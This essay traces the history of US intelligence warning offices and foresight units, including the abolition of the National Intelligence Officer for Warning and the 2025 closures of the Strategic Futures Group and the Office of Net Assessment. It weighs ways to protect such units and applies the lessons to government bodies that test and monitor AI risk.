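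In August 1978 the staff of the House intelligence committee reported on how well the agencies gave warning and recommended that the Director, Stansfield Turner, appoint a special assistant to "provide a focus for warning leadership." Turner did so within weeks, using a title suggested at an interagency meeting four years earlier. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA officer who had worked on warning before, became the first National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The next Alert Memorandum came out on 29 November.

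Events in Iran that autumn supported the committee's case. The U.S. House committee noted in a later report that in September the agencies' daily publication was still stressing that the Shah and his army could handle the unrest. The Shah fled the country in January 1979.

### What the officer could and could not do

Turner's directive of May 1979 gave the new officer fourteen responsibilities. The most important were to look through intelligence from all sources for anything that might call for a warning, to notice when analysts disagreed about what it meant, and to recommend warnings to the Director or the Deputy Director. When time was short, the officer could send a warning directly to the President and the National Security Council, with a copy going to the Director at the same time.

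The officer also chaired a Warning Working Group of senior people from the main agencies and the State and Defense Departments. At least once a month, each regional National Intelligence Officer had to lead a review of situations that might need a warning and report the results to the Director. Every agency had to name one official whose only duty was warning. To keep the armed forces involved, Turner required that either the officer or the officer's assistant come from the Defense Department.

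These were mostly powers to prompt other people. Turner told the officer to rely on existing organisations "to the maximum extent". CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) describes the Strategic Warning Staff, which now worked for the officer, as a joint team on loan from several agencies. A regional officer normally drafted each Alert Memorandum, and the Director issued it. The drafters could include dissenting views but seldom had any, which is a little surprising since Turner had asked the warning officer to look out for alternative interpretations.

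### An office that changed with its holder

For the first two years or so under Lehman and Turner, the agencies issued about one Alert Memorandum a month. By 1983 the memorandum had "a bad reputation" and had fallen into disuse, according to *Situation Report on Warning* (McManis, 1983). David McManis, who held the post at the time, had agreed with William Casey, Turner's successor, to work on the process of warning, so he organised seminars, a training syllabus and a conference for the heads of Washington's watch centres.

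McManis doubted that formal papers could compete with personal contacts. He wrote that a telephone call from the Director to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would always be more credible than a memorandum to a long list of recipients. He also thought analysts had become so afraid of false alarms that their bolder ideas surfaced too late or not at all. Allen, who later held the same post, relied much more on personal visits and his own probability estimates.

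In 1992 Robert Gates, then Director, asked a five-man task force whether the system still made sense after the Cold War. One member was George Carver, who had attacked the proposal for a devil's advocate in 1975. The DCI Task Force heard 47 witnesses, and its report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), called the creation of the post "a very meaningful step" but also "a token approach". Officials at the White House, at the Pentagon and in Congress had repeatedly praised the officer's work as insightful and generally ahead of emerging threats. But the officer's efforts had become a substitute for a wider warning programme across the agencies.

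The task force wanted to promote the officer to vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council and to give each major agency its own small warning unit alongside its line analysts. Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, accepted the units but refused the promotion. His decision, *Warning* (1992), made other changes to the job.

| | Turner, 1979 | Gates, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead to look | No limit | Six months at most |
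| Route for a warning | Through the Director, or straight to the President in an emergency | First to the Director and the agency heads; the Director decides whether policymakers see it |
| Officer's own view | Recommends warnings | May add a personal assessment if the agencies' paper is incomplete or misleading |
| Duty of other agencies | Lend staff and name a warning official | Run a warning unit and answer each warning report in writing |
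| Review of results | None | Every six months |

Gates wanted to avoid "a significant number of false alarms" while making sure that nobody could simply dismiss a warning. The written replies served both aims, and Israel's military intelligence later adopted a similar rule for its control department. But the procedure also let the agencies, including those whose judgement the officer was disputing, comment on a warning before it reached the people it was meant for. It is unclear whether the emergency route to the President survived. The six-month limit would have excluded many slow-moving dangers, which busy line analysts are perhaps the most likely to miss.

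Mary McCarthy, who held the post in the mid-1990s, treated warning as a specialised craft. She wrote in her 1998 article *The Mission to Warn: Disaster Looms* that the work "requires laborious, methodological, rigorous analytical work" as well as imagination and varied outlooks (quoted in Gilmour, 2021, *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture*). She regarded identifying a threat and communicating it as separate phases that each needed careful planning.

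John Bird and Kenneth Knight had almost opposite qualifications for the job. Bird was a specialist in Soviet forces who had a 32-year career at the CIA and ran the Strategic Warning Staff before he became warning officer, according to the Wilson Center's *John Bird*. Knight was not a specialist and saw that as an advantage. He had six or seven people to cover the whole world, and he told Erdmann and Mendonca in *Focused on foresight*, a June 2009 interview for the consultancy McKinsey, that they had to get used to being "the dumbest guy in the room".

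Knight, whose father had been a policeman in Washington, compared the two halves of his work to a stakeout and walking the beat. Analysts on a stakeout watch for a known event, such as one country invading another, while those on the beat look for anything that seems out of place. Knight felt much better about the stakeouts. He feared surprises that nobody had thought to watch for, and he spent much of his effort questioning experts' assumptions.

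Knight decided when to warn by weighing an event's likelihood against its impact, and waited for more evidence when the impact was low or moderate. This is close to the decision rule for warnings. He also encouraged analysts to say whether a risk was rising or falling, because those who had to give a yes-or-no answer waited until the evidence was overwhelming. Knight thought his office had struck a decent balance between missing events and raising false alarms, and guessed that it had not done too badly because he still had his job after five years.

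### What happened in 2011

The position of National Intelligence Officer for Warning ended in 2011, and warning became "the mission of all analysts", according to the RAND report *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018). The report does not give the month or the reasons, and no official explanation appears to be public.

The wider changes of the time are better documented. James Clapper became Director of National Intelligence in August 2010 and began a review of his office. On 10 February 2011 he told the House intelligence committee that it would shrink, which he thought was probably appropriate after ten years of generous funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* (2011) reported that he had decided to reduce or eliminate functions that were not core missions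 and were "not required by law or executive order". He had not yet given details, and the reported remarks do not mention the warning post.

Clapper also created National Intelligence Managers, each responsible for everything the agencies did on one region or subject, from collection to budgets. Kojm (2015), in *Change and Continuity*, describes the effect on the National Intelligence Council, which he chaired from 2009 to 2014. Some of its officers openly opposed the plan, and people wondered whether the council would survive. The council survived, and its output doubled between 2010 and 2014 while its staff fell by 6%. It gained its first officers for cyber issues and for technology during Kojm's time, but he does not mention the loss of its officer for warning.

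Some plausible reasons for abolishing the post can be inferred from these facts. The post seems to meet Clapper's test for elimination, since a Director had created it by his own directive. An officer who covered every subject would have fitted poorly into a scheme that gave each subject to one manager. Closing the post would also have freed a senior position when money was tight and the council wanted new specialists.

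Nothing public suggests that Clapper closed the office because it had raised too many false alarms or missed something important. The Arab uprisings had surprised Washington that winter, but no known document connects them with the decision. The abolition is therefore not a clear example of a warning unit losing influence because its alarms went unconfirmed. The office may simply have been small and without a strong defender during a reorganisation.

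Turner's directive had already given every agency the duty to warn. An undated National Security Agency course notice in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, written while the post still existed, begins "Warning is everybody's business". The United States combined this shared duty with a separate office for three decades, and when it abolished the office in 2011, officials relied on the existing duty instead of inventing a new arrangement.

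### The case for giving the duty to every analyst

Line analysts know the most about their subjects. An analyst who has followed one army for ten years should notice an unusual movement before a staff of seven that covers the whole world, and can better judge whether it matters. The small staff also depends on line analysts for nearly everything it learns.

If the warning staff disagrees with the line analysts, a busy official receives conflicting messages from the government's expert on the country and a generalist whose job is to warn of threats. Most officials would believe the expert, and would usually be right. If the staff agrees with the line analysts, it has duplicated their work.

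A separate warning office may also make everyone else less careful. The 1992 task force found something similar when it called the officer's efforts a substitute for a wider programme. Weinbaum and colleagues mention a related objection, that the mission comes to depend on one person's character and contacts while the regional offices neglect it. The difference between Lehman's monthly memoranda and McManis's training courses gives this objection some support.

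A warning officer may not be the best person to deliver bad news. Proctor sees "a degree of romanticism" in the image of an officer who bravely walks into a room to announce a looming threat. Daily briefers have had time to earn a leader's trust and know what that leader cares about. Haass listened to Allen in July 1990 but did not change his mind.

The best example on this side is the warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the ordinary agencies gave more than ten years after the United States abolished the post.

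### The case for a dedicated post

John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who taught strategic warning at the National Intelligence University, make the fullest argument for a separate unit in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019). They think American warning has deteriorated because of too much emphasis on current intelligence, a decline in specialised training, and the loss of key posts such as this one. They call the present arrangement "every analyst a warning analyst" and do not believe that line analysts can do the work or that their managers will support it.

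The first problem is that current intelligence takes time away from warning. Gentry and Gordon call this "the tyranny of current intelligence". McManis complained of it in 1983, when faster collection was already turning analysts into data processors who reported what had just happened instead of estimating what might happen next. The pressure seems to have grown after 2010. According to Kojm, the National Intelligence Council tripled its analysis for senior policy meetings between 2010 and 2014, and it chose the subject of only a few major papers a year. Kojm regards the increase as a success, and it probably was for the officials at those meetings. But analysts who are busy answering policymakers' questions have less time to look for dangers that policymakers haven't asked about.

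Line analysts also have earlier judgements to defend. Knight pointed out that experts rise because they have a good framework for understanding their subject, and that surprises often occur when the framework stops applying. He said that asking them to abandon it in the middle of a crisis "goes against human nature". The American analysts of October 1973 knew a great deal about Egypt, but this did not help them. Training can make people more aware of the problem, but Knight also wanted an institutional check because he assumed training would never fully solve it.

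The last argument is that if every analyst is responsible for warning, nobody in particular is accountable when no warning comes. An office can also adopt the language of warning without doing much to warn. Proctor describes analysts adding a closing paragraph of warning to a routine paper, and suspects that they usually do so to protect themselves from later blame. Grabo had complained of much the same habit decades earlier.

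Gentry and Gordon propose a small unit of senior analysts who could bypass the usual coordination between agencies. In the review *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz, an intelligence officer with 15 years' experience, objects that Gentry and Gordon do not consider how such a unit could go wrong. Its members could fall into groupthink, look only for evidence that confirmed their fears, or pick out the reports that suited them. Coordination is slow and weakens the wording, but it exposes a paper to people who might spot these faults.

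Manosevitz also criticises them for dismissing prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, even though they say they want to improve warning's "batting average". He points out that improving an average requires keeping score. He thinks they pass over cyber threats too quickly because such threats do not suit lists of indicators, and that they neglect decisions about what intelligence to collect. He also thinks policymakers care whether analysis is useful, not whether it is labelled as warning.

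One of the book's own cases weakens its argument for a separate warning unit. In October 1990 American intelligence correctly warned that Yugoslavia was close to collapse, but senior policymakers ignored the warning because it was unwelcome. A separate unit could hardly have improved on the analysis, and it would have faced the same unwilling policymakers.

### What the two sides would have to show

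Invented figures can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose line analysts notice 80% of serious dangers on their own, and a warning officer catches 30% of those they miss. Together they would catch 86%. But if the analysts relax because someone else is watching, and their rate falls to 70%, the combined figure would be 79%, slightly worse than the 80% caught with no warning officer.

The officer's independence matters just as much. An officer who reads the same reports and shares the same assumptions as the line analysts might catch only 5% of what they miss. Even if nobody relaxed, the total share caught would rise only from 80% to 81%.

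Nobody has measured either effect. The task force's complaint suggests that agencies did leave some of the warning work to the officer, while its praise for the officer's reports suggests that they contained things other papers lacked. The task force recommended that line analysts and dedicated units both work on warning, and that still seems the most sensible conclusion from the evidence. The units would have to be small enough that nobody could mistake them for the whole warning system.

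Abolishing the office could still have improved warning if managers had then given line analysts the time and training to do it, but there is little sign that they did. Weinbaum and colleagues found only one mention of warning in the 2014 National Intelligence Strategy. The directive that sets standards for all analytic papers did not explain how those standards applied to warning. Some analysts had useful new techniques, including forecasts that combine many people's judgements, but most analysts did not use them routinely.

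### After the abolition

The Pentagon kept its own warning specialists. The task force had found in 1992 that only the military programme had an extensive warning system. The Defense Warning Network continued this tradition, and its handbook has gone through four editions since 2012. The network still relies on lists of indicators, but Proctor adds that analysts may need several lists for one enemy. A slow build-up to a conventional invasion would look different from a sudden crisis that ends in missile strikes.

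The network raises its watch condition when a threat crosses a preset threshold. Proctor notes that this can leave leaders without a report for so long that they think nobody is watching, but that reporting every small change would teach them to ignore the reports. Most defence warning has dealt with well-defined, lasting military problems, which Knight calls "stakeouts". The loss of his office probably mattered more for what he calls "the beat".

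The National Intelligence Council has also moved partway back. By 2018 it was trying out new warning papers and testing whether some of its officers needed a special adviser for warning. Weinbaum and colleagues thought this looked like a return to an earlier era in a different form.

It is hard to judge the change by what happened next. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul, and China built up islands in the South China Sea. In each case the agencies said they had given warning, but some policymakers replied that it had come too late to guide action or that they had no workable options. The warning about Ukraine in 2021–22 was much better, although The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response did not match the warning's clarity or urgency.

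The earlier record is just as mixed. Allen was right about Kuwait, but the United States had a warning officer when al-Qaeda attacked in September 2001.

These events are hard to score as successes or failures. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. The warnings about Ukraine were right about Russia's intentions but wrong about its army, so whether they count for or against distributed warning depends on which of the two is being scored.

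There are also too few events to measure the post's effect. Suppose the country faces ten serious surprises in a decade, and a dedicated post raises the share it detects from 70% to 80%. That would be a valuable improvement, but the country would still have about a 40% chance of detecting no more surprises in a decade with the post than in a decade without it. Technology, adversaries and presidents also changed after 2011. The Defense Warning Network operated throughout, so the United States has never tried purely distributed warning.

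### Canada and Britain

Canada comes closer to having no warning specialists. Gilmour, who worked in the country's national security community, calls its capacity for strategic warning negligible and "arguably non-existent". He remembers officials at the centre of government asking what was happening or had just happened, but rarely, if ever, what could happen.

He would put a small unit in the Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister, and staff it from several agencies. Its analysts would look six to 24 months ahead and hand a threat to the line analysts once it became a daily concern, so that the unit did not gradually become another current intelligence office. Placing it at the centre of government would give it standing and help it get information from other agencies. He also suggests Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme as a model. It links many departments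 through a shared computer system, and a secretariat narrows their long list of unlikely but dangerous events to a few for decision-makers.

Gilmour acknowledges that his case is weak, since Canada has limited global interests, relies heavily on its allies' reporting, and has arguably managed for thirty years without a warning unit. The only recent surprise he offers as possible evidence of harm is the COVID-19 pandemic. Canada's experience may therefore show mainly that a country can do without such a unit if its allies have large intelligence services. Relying on them could still fail if they missed something or if a danger concerned Canada alone.

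In Britain, early warning is one of the duties of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the policy departments. Its papers are typically five to seven pages long and, according to Kojm, mix intelligence judgements with policy ones. The people who would have to respond to a warning therefore help to write it, unlike in Washington in 1990.

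The drawback is that a committee of busy people can go too long without reassessing a subject. The British committee completed a full assessment of the Argentine threat to the Falkland Islands in July 1981 and had not produced another when Argentina invaded the following April. Its members knew about the dispute, but none had the sole job of checking whether the assessment still held.

A committee may also overlook dangers that seem outside its remit. In *Learning to be less surprised by surprises like COVID-19*, written during the pandemic, David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, called for a review of which national security warning processes would best cover natural hazards as well as malign threats. He wanted governments to have enough notice for an honest debate about whether to pay for precautions, a debate they would have to hold before anyone could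 be sure the danger was real.

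## Why warning and foresight units are closed, and what protects them

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, closed a small foresight unit that tried to give the kind of long notice Omand wanted, after deciding that its next report was political. The unit had written the latest reports in a series that raised the possibility of a global pandemic years before COVID-19. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had closed the Pentagon's own long-range unit, and the armed forces had already disbanded many of their red teams. No official is known to have cited unconfirmed alarms as a reason for any of these closures.

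### The Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the National Intelligence Council and wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on how the world might change over the next fifteen to twenty years. The first edition appeared in 1997, and a new one followed every four or five years, usually between a presidential election and the inauguration. The group's start date is unclear. By 2008 the council had a Long-Range Analysis Unit, for which a contractor ran three workshops on future security for the edition looking ahead to 2025, according to the Long Term Strategy Group's *2025 Security Environment*. The Strategic Futures Group may have been the same unit under a new name.

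On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation of her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that a "deep state" within the intelligence agencies had used the group to promote a partisan agenda. As evidence, it cited a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis to push an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

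The officials published none of the draft and did not name the standards it had allegedly broken. Lillis's CNN report, *Gabbard announces more cuts to top US intelligence agency*, noted that they gave no evidence for the charge, and that Gabbard and her team had themselves faced allegations of pressing analysts to change their conclusions.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda. Other former officials told The New York Times that the findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, defended the series in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, reposted by QOSHE, by pointing out that earlier editions had identified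 pandemics and increased migration as possibilities.

None of this settles whether the draft was biased, since Sullivan had served the previous administration and good forecasts in old editions are weak evidence about a new one. The climate explanation has some circumstantial support, because Gabbard had already left climate change out of that spring's threat assessment. When Senator Angus King told her that all 11 earlier assessments had included it, she replied that she had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" (Asia Times, 2025).

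Still, ODNI had the draft and could have released the passages it objected to, so the burden of proof was on Gabbard's side. Her officials also conflated two complaints, that the analysts had broken the rules of Intelligence Community Directive 203 and that their findings conflicted with the president's priorities. Breaking those rules is poor work, but analysts whose findings conflict with a president's priorities may be following the directive, which also requires independence from political considerations. The charge of neglect is also odd, because the officials themselves described the group's main role as producing one report every four years, and it had drafted that report.

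Saving money does not seem to have been the main motive. The officials estimated yearly savings of $7 million to $40 million from each of four other bodies they were shrinking or merging, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. The whole reorganisation was supposed to save more than $700 million a year. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* gave staff numbers of nearly 2,000 in February, about 1,500 in mid-August and about 1,300 once the reorganisation was complete. That is a cut of roughly 35%, although ODNI (2025) put the cut at "over 40%" in its press release and "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet.

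Managers reached these numbers by cutting posts, leaving vacancies open and returning loaned staff to their home agencies. They moved the core work of three specialist centres, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into other parts of ODNI, mainly the National Intelligence Council. The Strategic Futures Group and a council of outside advisers were abolished. Tom Cotton, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the plan. Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, agreed that the office needed reform but objected to Gabbard's record of politicising intelligence.

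By late 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had revived the group or finished its report. Gabbard, who had closed the group, had left. Defense Priorities' *Tulsi Gabbard Takes the Exit Ramp* (2026) discussed her departure that May. But each edition took experienced staff many months, and a new director would first have to hire them.

### The Office of Net Assessment

President Nixon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare American military power with that of other countries and to study threats 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall directed it for its first 41 years. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, defended it in an article published by the think tank CNAS (2025). He wrote that its staff of about a dozen had foreseen the return of great-power competition and the Chinese military challenge decades in advance. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that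 the office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025. His memo, which Breaking Defense obtained and reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), moved the civilians to other Pentagon jobs, returned the military staff to their services, and cancelled the office's research contracts. It also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office around Hegseth's priorities. A spokesman said the Pentagon wanted to focus its resources on "the most pressing national security challenges".

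In February Senator Chuck Grassley had accused the office of wasting money and not doing its job, and had asked what net assessments it had produced since 2007. The question was fair, because an office whose work is mostly secret can hardly prove its worth to outsiders. The day after Hegseth's order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, took this as confirmation that politics was at least part of the motive (RSIS 2025). That reading seems right, since the Pentagon volunteered the accusation.

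*Office of Net Assessment*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had since restored the office but downgraded it, and adds that its budget shrank. Yet the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the office and its director as disestablished in a historical list of its senior posts dated August 2026. Both accounts can be true if the restored office no longer has a director who ranks as a principal adviser to the defence secretary.

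### Red teams in the armed forces

American military red teams declined more slowly, and their decline drew much less attention. Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–13, traces their rise to the planning failures of the Iraq war. In 2004 the Army founded a school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to teach planners to question their assumptions. Within a decade many of the major commands had adopted its methods.

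In 2013 Gerber's team challenged two assumptions behind the command's plans: that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that President Assad of Syria would soon fall. Both doubts were justified, since Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021 and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners accepted at the time that the team might be right, but they had no orders to write contingency plans for those outcomes, and nobody had to present the alternatives to the decision-makers.

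The Army closed the school in 2021 and named no successor. Many commands kept teams that imitate an enemy but dropped those that questioned the command's own reasoning. Gerber blames shortages of time and money, and people's dislike of being challenged. As a former member she is not neutral, but commanders did close red teams even though official doctrine had encouraged their use since 2016.

### How units lose their standing

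An office that publishes every few years is easy to forget. A president who gets one *Global Trends* report per term has little reason to notice that its writers have gone. *Analysis*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure (the WMD Commission), describes the pressure on analysts to write for the President's daily briefing. One analyst told the commissioners that an office with nothing in the briefing had a bare cupboard. Another was so busy with current reporting on Iraq that he stopped reading his daily intelligence and had a junior colleague who knew nothing about Iraqi weapons pick out items for him.

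Dependence on one person is just as dangerous. Marshall's office survived an earlier threat to its budget in 2013, when he was 92 and had advised defence secretaries for four decades. His successor, after ten years in the job, could not save the office. The CIA's Red Cell has also relied on supportive directors. Using staff on loan makes a unit even more vulnerable, because a director can break it up by sending them back, without dismissing anyone.

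A unit can try to make itself more useful by working on current problems. When Defence Secretary Ashton Carter chose Marshall's successor in 2015, he reportedly wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the usual long-range studies. But a unit that follows current threats competes with much larger offices. In a fact sheet, Gabbard's officials called the three specialist centres redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored the same subjects. They also objected to some long-range work, telling the intelligence agencies' research arm to stop investing in long-term concepts that might not prove relevant.

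Budget cutters also look for work that no law requires, as James Clapper did in 2011 before the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning disappeared. Hegseth used a similar test in May 2025 when he cut the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited "non-statutory functions" to justify the cuts.

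### Whether unconfirmed alarms closed any of them

The table compares five closures with two bodies that lasted.

| Body | Age at closure | Legal basis | Patron | Main product | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee | 24 years | Agreement between agencies | Agency heads jointly | Weekly report | Outdated way of working |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | 33 years | Director's directive | Director of Central, later National, Intelligence | Warnings and personal briefings | Warning became every analyst's job |
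| Army red team school | 17 years | No statute known | Army leaders | Trained planners | None known |
| Office of Net Assessment | 51 years; later restored at lower rank | Pentagon directive | Defence secretary | Secret long-range studies | More pressing challenges |
| Strategic Futures Group | Unclear; reports began in 1997 | No statute known | Director of National Intelligence | *Global Trends* | Partisan agenda |
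| Israel's control department | Still open; founded 1974 | No statute | Head of military intelligence | Dissenting papers | – |
| CIA Red Cell | Open in 2021; founded 2001 | No statute known | CIA director | Short speculative memos | – |

Officials did not cite unconfirmed alarms as a reason for any of the five closures. This is weak evidence that such alarms don't lead to closures, because only two of the five units, the Watch Committee and the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, regularly raised alarms that a leader could check. A president cannot check a forecast for 2040 while in office, and a red team mostly questions plans. Even if unconfirmed alarms caused 30% of all closures of warning units and officials always admitted it, there would be a 49% chance of finding no such admission in two closures.

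Officials may also leave the real cause of a closure unsaid. A unit that has annoyed its readers with false alarms will have few defenders at the next budget cut, and the official reason for closing it will be redundancy. The Alert Memorandum comes closest to an example, since it had a bad reputation by 1983, but the office behind it lasted another 28 years.

The available evidence suggests that the two closures of 2025 resulted more from political hostility than from any record of failed warnings. The earlier closures look like ordinary reorganisations that nobody powerful opposed. A unit can also stay open but lose most of its capacity, as the Israeli department had by 2023, when it was down to one civilian and a few reservists.

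### The WMD Commission's protected unit

Twenty years earlier, the WMD Commission had proposed a partial solution to this problem. A long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council would "wall off" its analysts from daily demands. At least half of them would come from other agencies, typically for two years, and then return to their old offices with a deeper knowledge of their subjects. The commissioners thought rotation would also keep the unit from pursuing questions that interested only its own members. They chose the council because agencies already saw it as an honest broker.

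The Long-Range Analysis Unit of 2008 resembles this proposal in name, place and purpose, though it is not certain that the proposal led to the unit. The commissioners had wanted a unit that led in-depth projects across all the agencies and regularly challenged their judgements. By 2025 ODNI was describing the Strategic Futures Group mainly as the producer of one report every four years, a much narrower role. Meanwhile, the rest of the council had become busier with papers for policy meetings, as Kojm's account of 2010–14 shows.

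The commissioners wanted to isolate the unit from urgent requests, but their design did not protect it from the Director, who controlled its budget, staff and right to publish. They seem to have worried more about leaders ignoring long-range analysis than about leaders reading it and taking offence.

### Possible protections and what they cost

A basis in law offers limited protection. A 2020 act of Congress requires ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, so the 2026 edition still came out seven months after Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group. *Global Trends*, which was apparently published only by custom, did not appear. But the legal requirement did not prevent the 2025 assessment from omitting climate change, and the 2026 edition looks mainly one year ahead, so it does not replace *Global Trends*.

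A legal mandate can keep an office open without protecting its staffing, as happened at the Pentagon's testing office. Congress requires the office to exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025), and Hegseth left it open. But he cut its staff by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports.

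Congress can also close offices it created. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science from 1974 until 1995, when a new Republican majority that considered the office wasteful and hostile to the party's interests stopped funding it.

A stronger law would list a unit's duties and set a minimum staff. But a list written for the dangers of one decade may suit the next poorly, and budget cutters can treat any duty missing from it as optional.

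A fixed reporting date makes a missing report obvious, but the choice of date matters. *Global Trends* usually came out between an election and the inauguration, so a new president's team inherited a forecast prepared under the last one. After a change of party, the new team is especially unlikely to trust such a forecast. Publishing in the middle of a term would avoid this problem, but analysts might then soften their findings to please the leaders they serve. Any fixed date also obliges a unit to publish even when it has nothing new to say, which was part of Grabo's complaint about weekly reports.

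Direct access to senior leaders keeps other offices from weakening a unit's findings. The director of net assessment had such access for half a century as a principal adviser to the defence secretary. But a unit that depends on one important reader can lose its support when that reader is replaced, and Hegseth was able to order the Office of Net Assessment closed with a memo. Giving a second reader, such as a congressional committee, a right to the same papers would make a unit less dependent on one person, though officials might then tell the unit less for fear of leaks.

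Rotating staff through a unit, as the WMD Commission favoured, keeps it in touch with the rest of the intelligence community and gives it former members in many agencies. But rotation relies on borrowed staff, whom directors find easiest to remove. Combining a permanent core with rotating staff seems the best compromise, and the commission allowed for this.

A unit with a second useful product has more readers who would miss it if it closed. The commissioners warned that an office responsible only for dissent risked losing credibility and would develop biases of its own, so they wanted their unit to do research as well. The same reasoning applies to a unit that only raises alarms. But the second product must leave enough time for warning, which daily reporting almost never does. Training, or in-depth studies that other offices request, would be safer.

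Gerber would protect the work more than the unit. She wants every review of a war plan to include a check of its main assumptions, and planners to record why they reject a red team's findings. These requirements would be harder to abolish quietly than a single office. Only commands that plan continuously for major wars would need a permanent team. In commands without one, though, planners would mostly be checking their own assumptions.

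Outside review might have made the most difference in August 2025. If a panel chosen by both parties had compared the draft of *Global Trends* with the published standards, its findings would have either supported Gabbard's charge or discredited it. Such a panel would need access to secret material and members whom both sides trusted. Officials can easily choose reviewers for their opinions, as the Team B exercise of 1976 showed.

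The timing of a review also matters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the cuts to the weapons testing office (DOT&E). It found that they had "reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee" the tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (August 2026). By the date of that letter, the staff had been gone for more than a year.

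## What the record implies for bodies that monitor AI risk

Few of the bodies that watch for severe risks from AI seem to have any basis in law, so a minister could close most of them as easily as Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group. But leaders are listening for now. On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham published the letter the next day and read parts of it to a committee of MPs.

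### Who watches for AI risk

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for national security dangers because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, whereas Kenneth Knight's warning office had six or seven people.

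The institute is part of a government department and cannot regulate anyone. It tests many models before release, but only because companies agree. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Agreement did not guarantee the institute access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House dropped its request in October, and the institute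 regained access after 17 days.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the current administration's policies, so the terms of access can change from one administration to the next.

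The International AI Safety Report is a review of published research, written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. It makes no policy recommendations, and nobody has to respond to it.

No intelligence service is publicly known to have a unit whose only duty is to warn of AI risk. In the United States, the work presumably falls to line analysts and to whichever national intelligence officers cover technology and cyber issues.

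| Body | Task | Basis | Access to unreleased models | Who receives its warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests models and studies risks | Government decision | Voluntary | Ministers and the public |
| CAISI | Tests models for security risks | Agreements with companies | Voluntary | Commerce Department and other agencies |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research | Agreement among governments | None of its own | Governments and the public |
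| Intelligence agencies | Cover AI among many other subjects | General intelligence laws | None known | National leaders |

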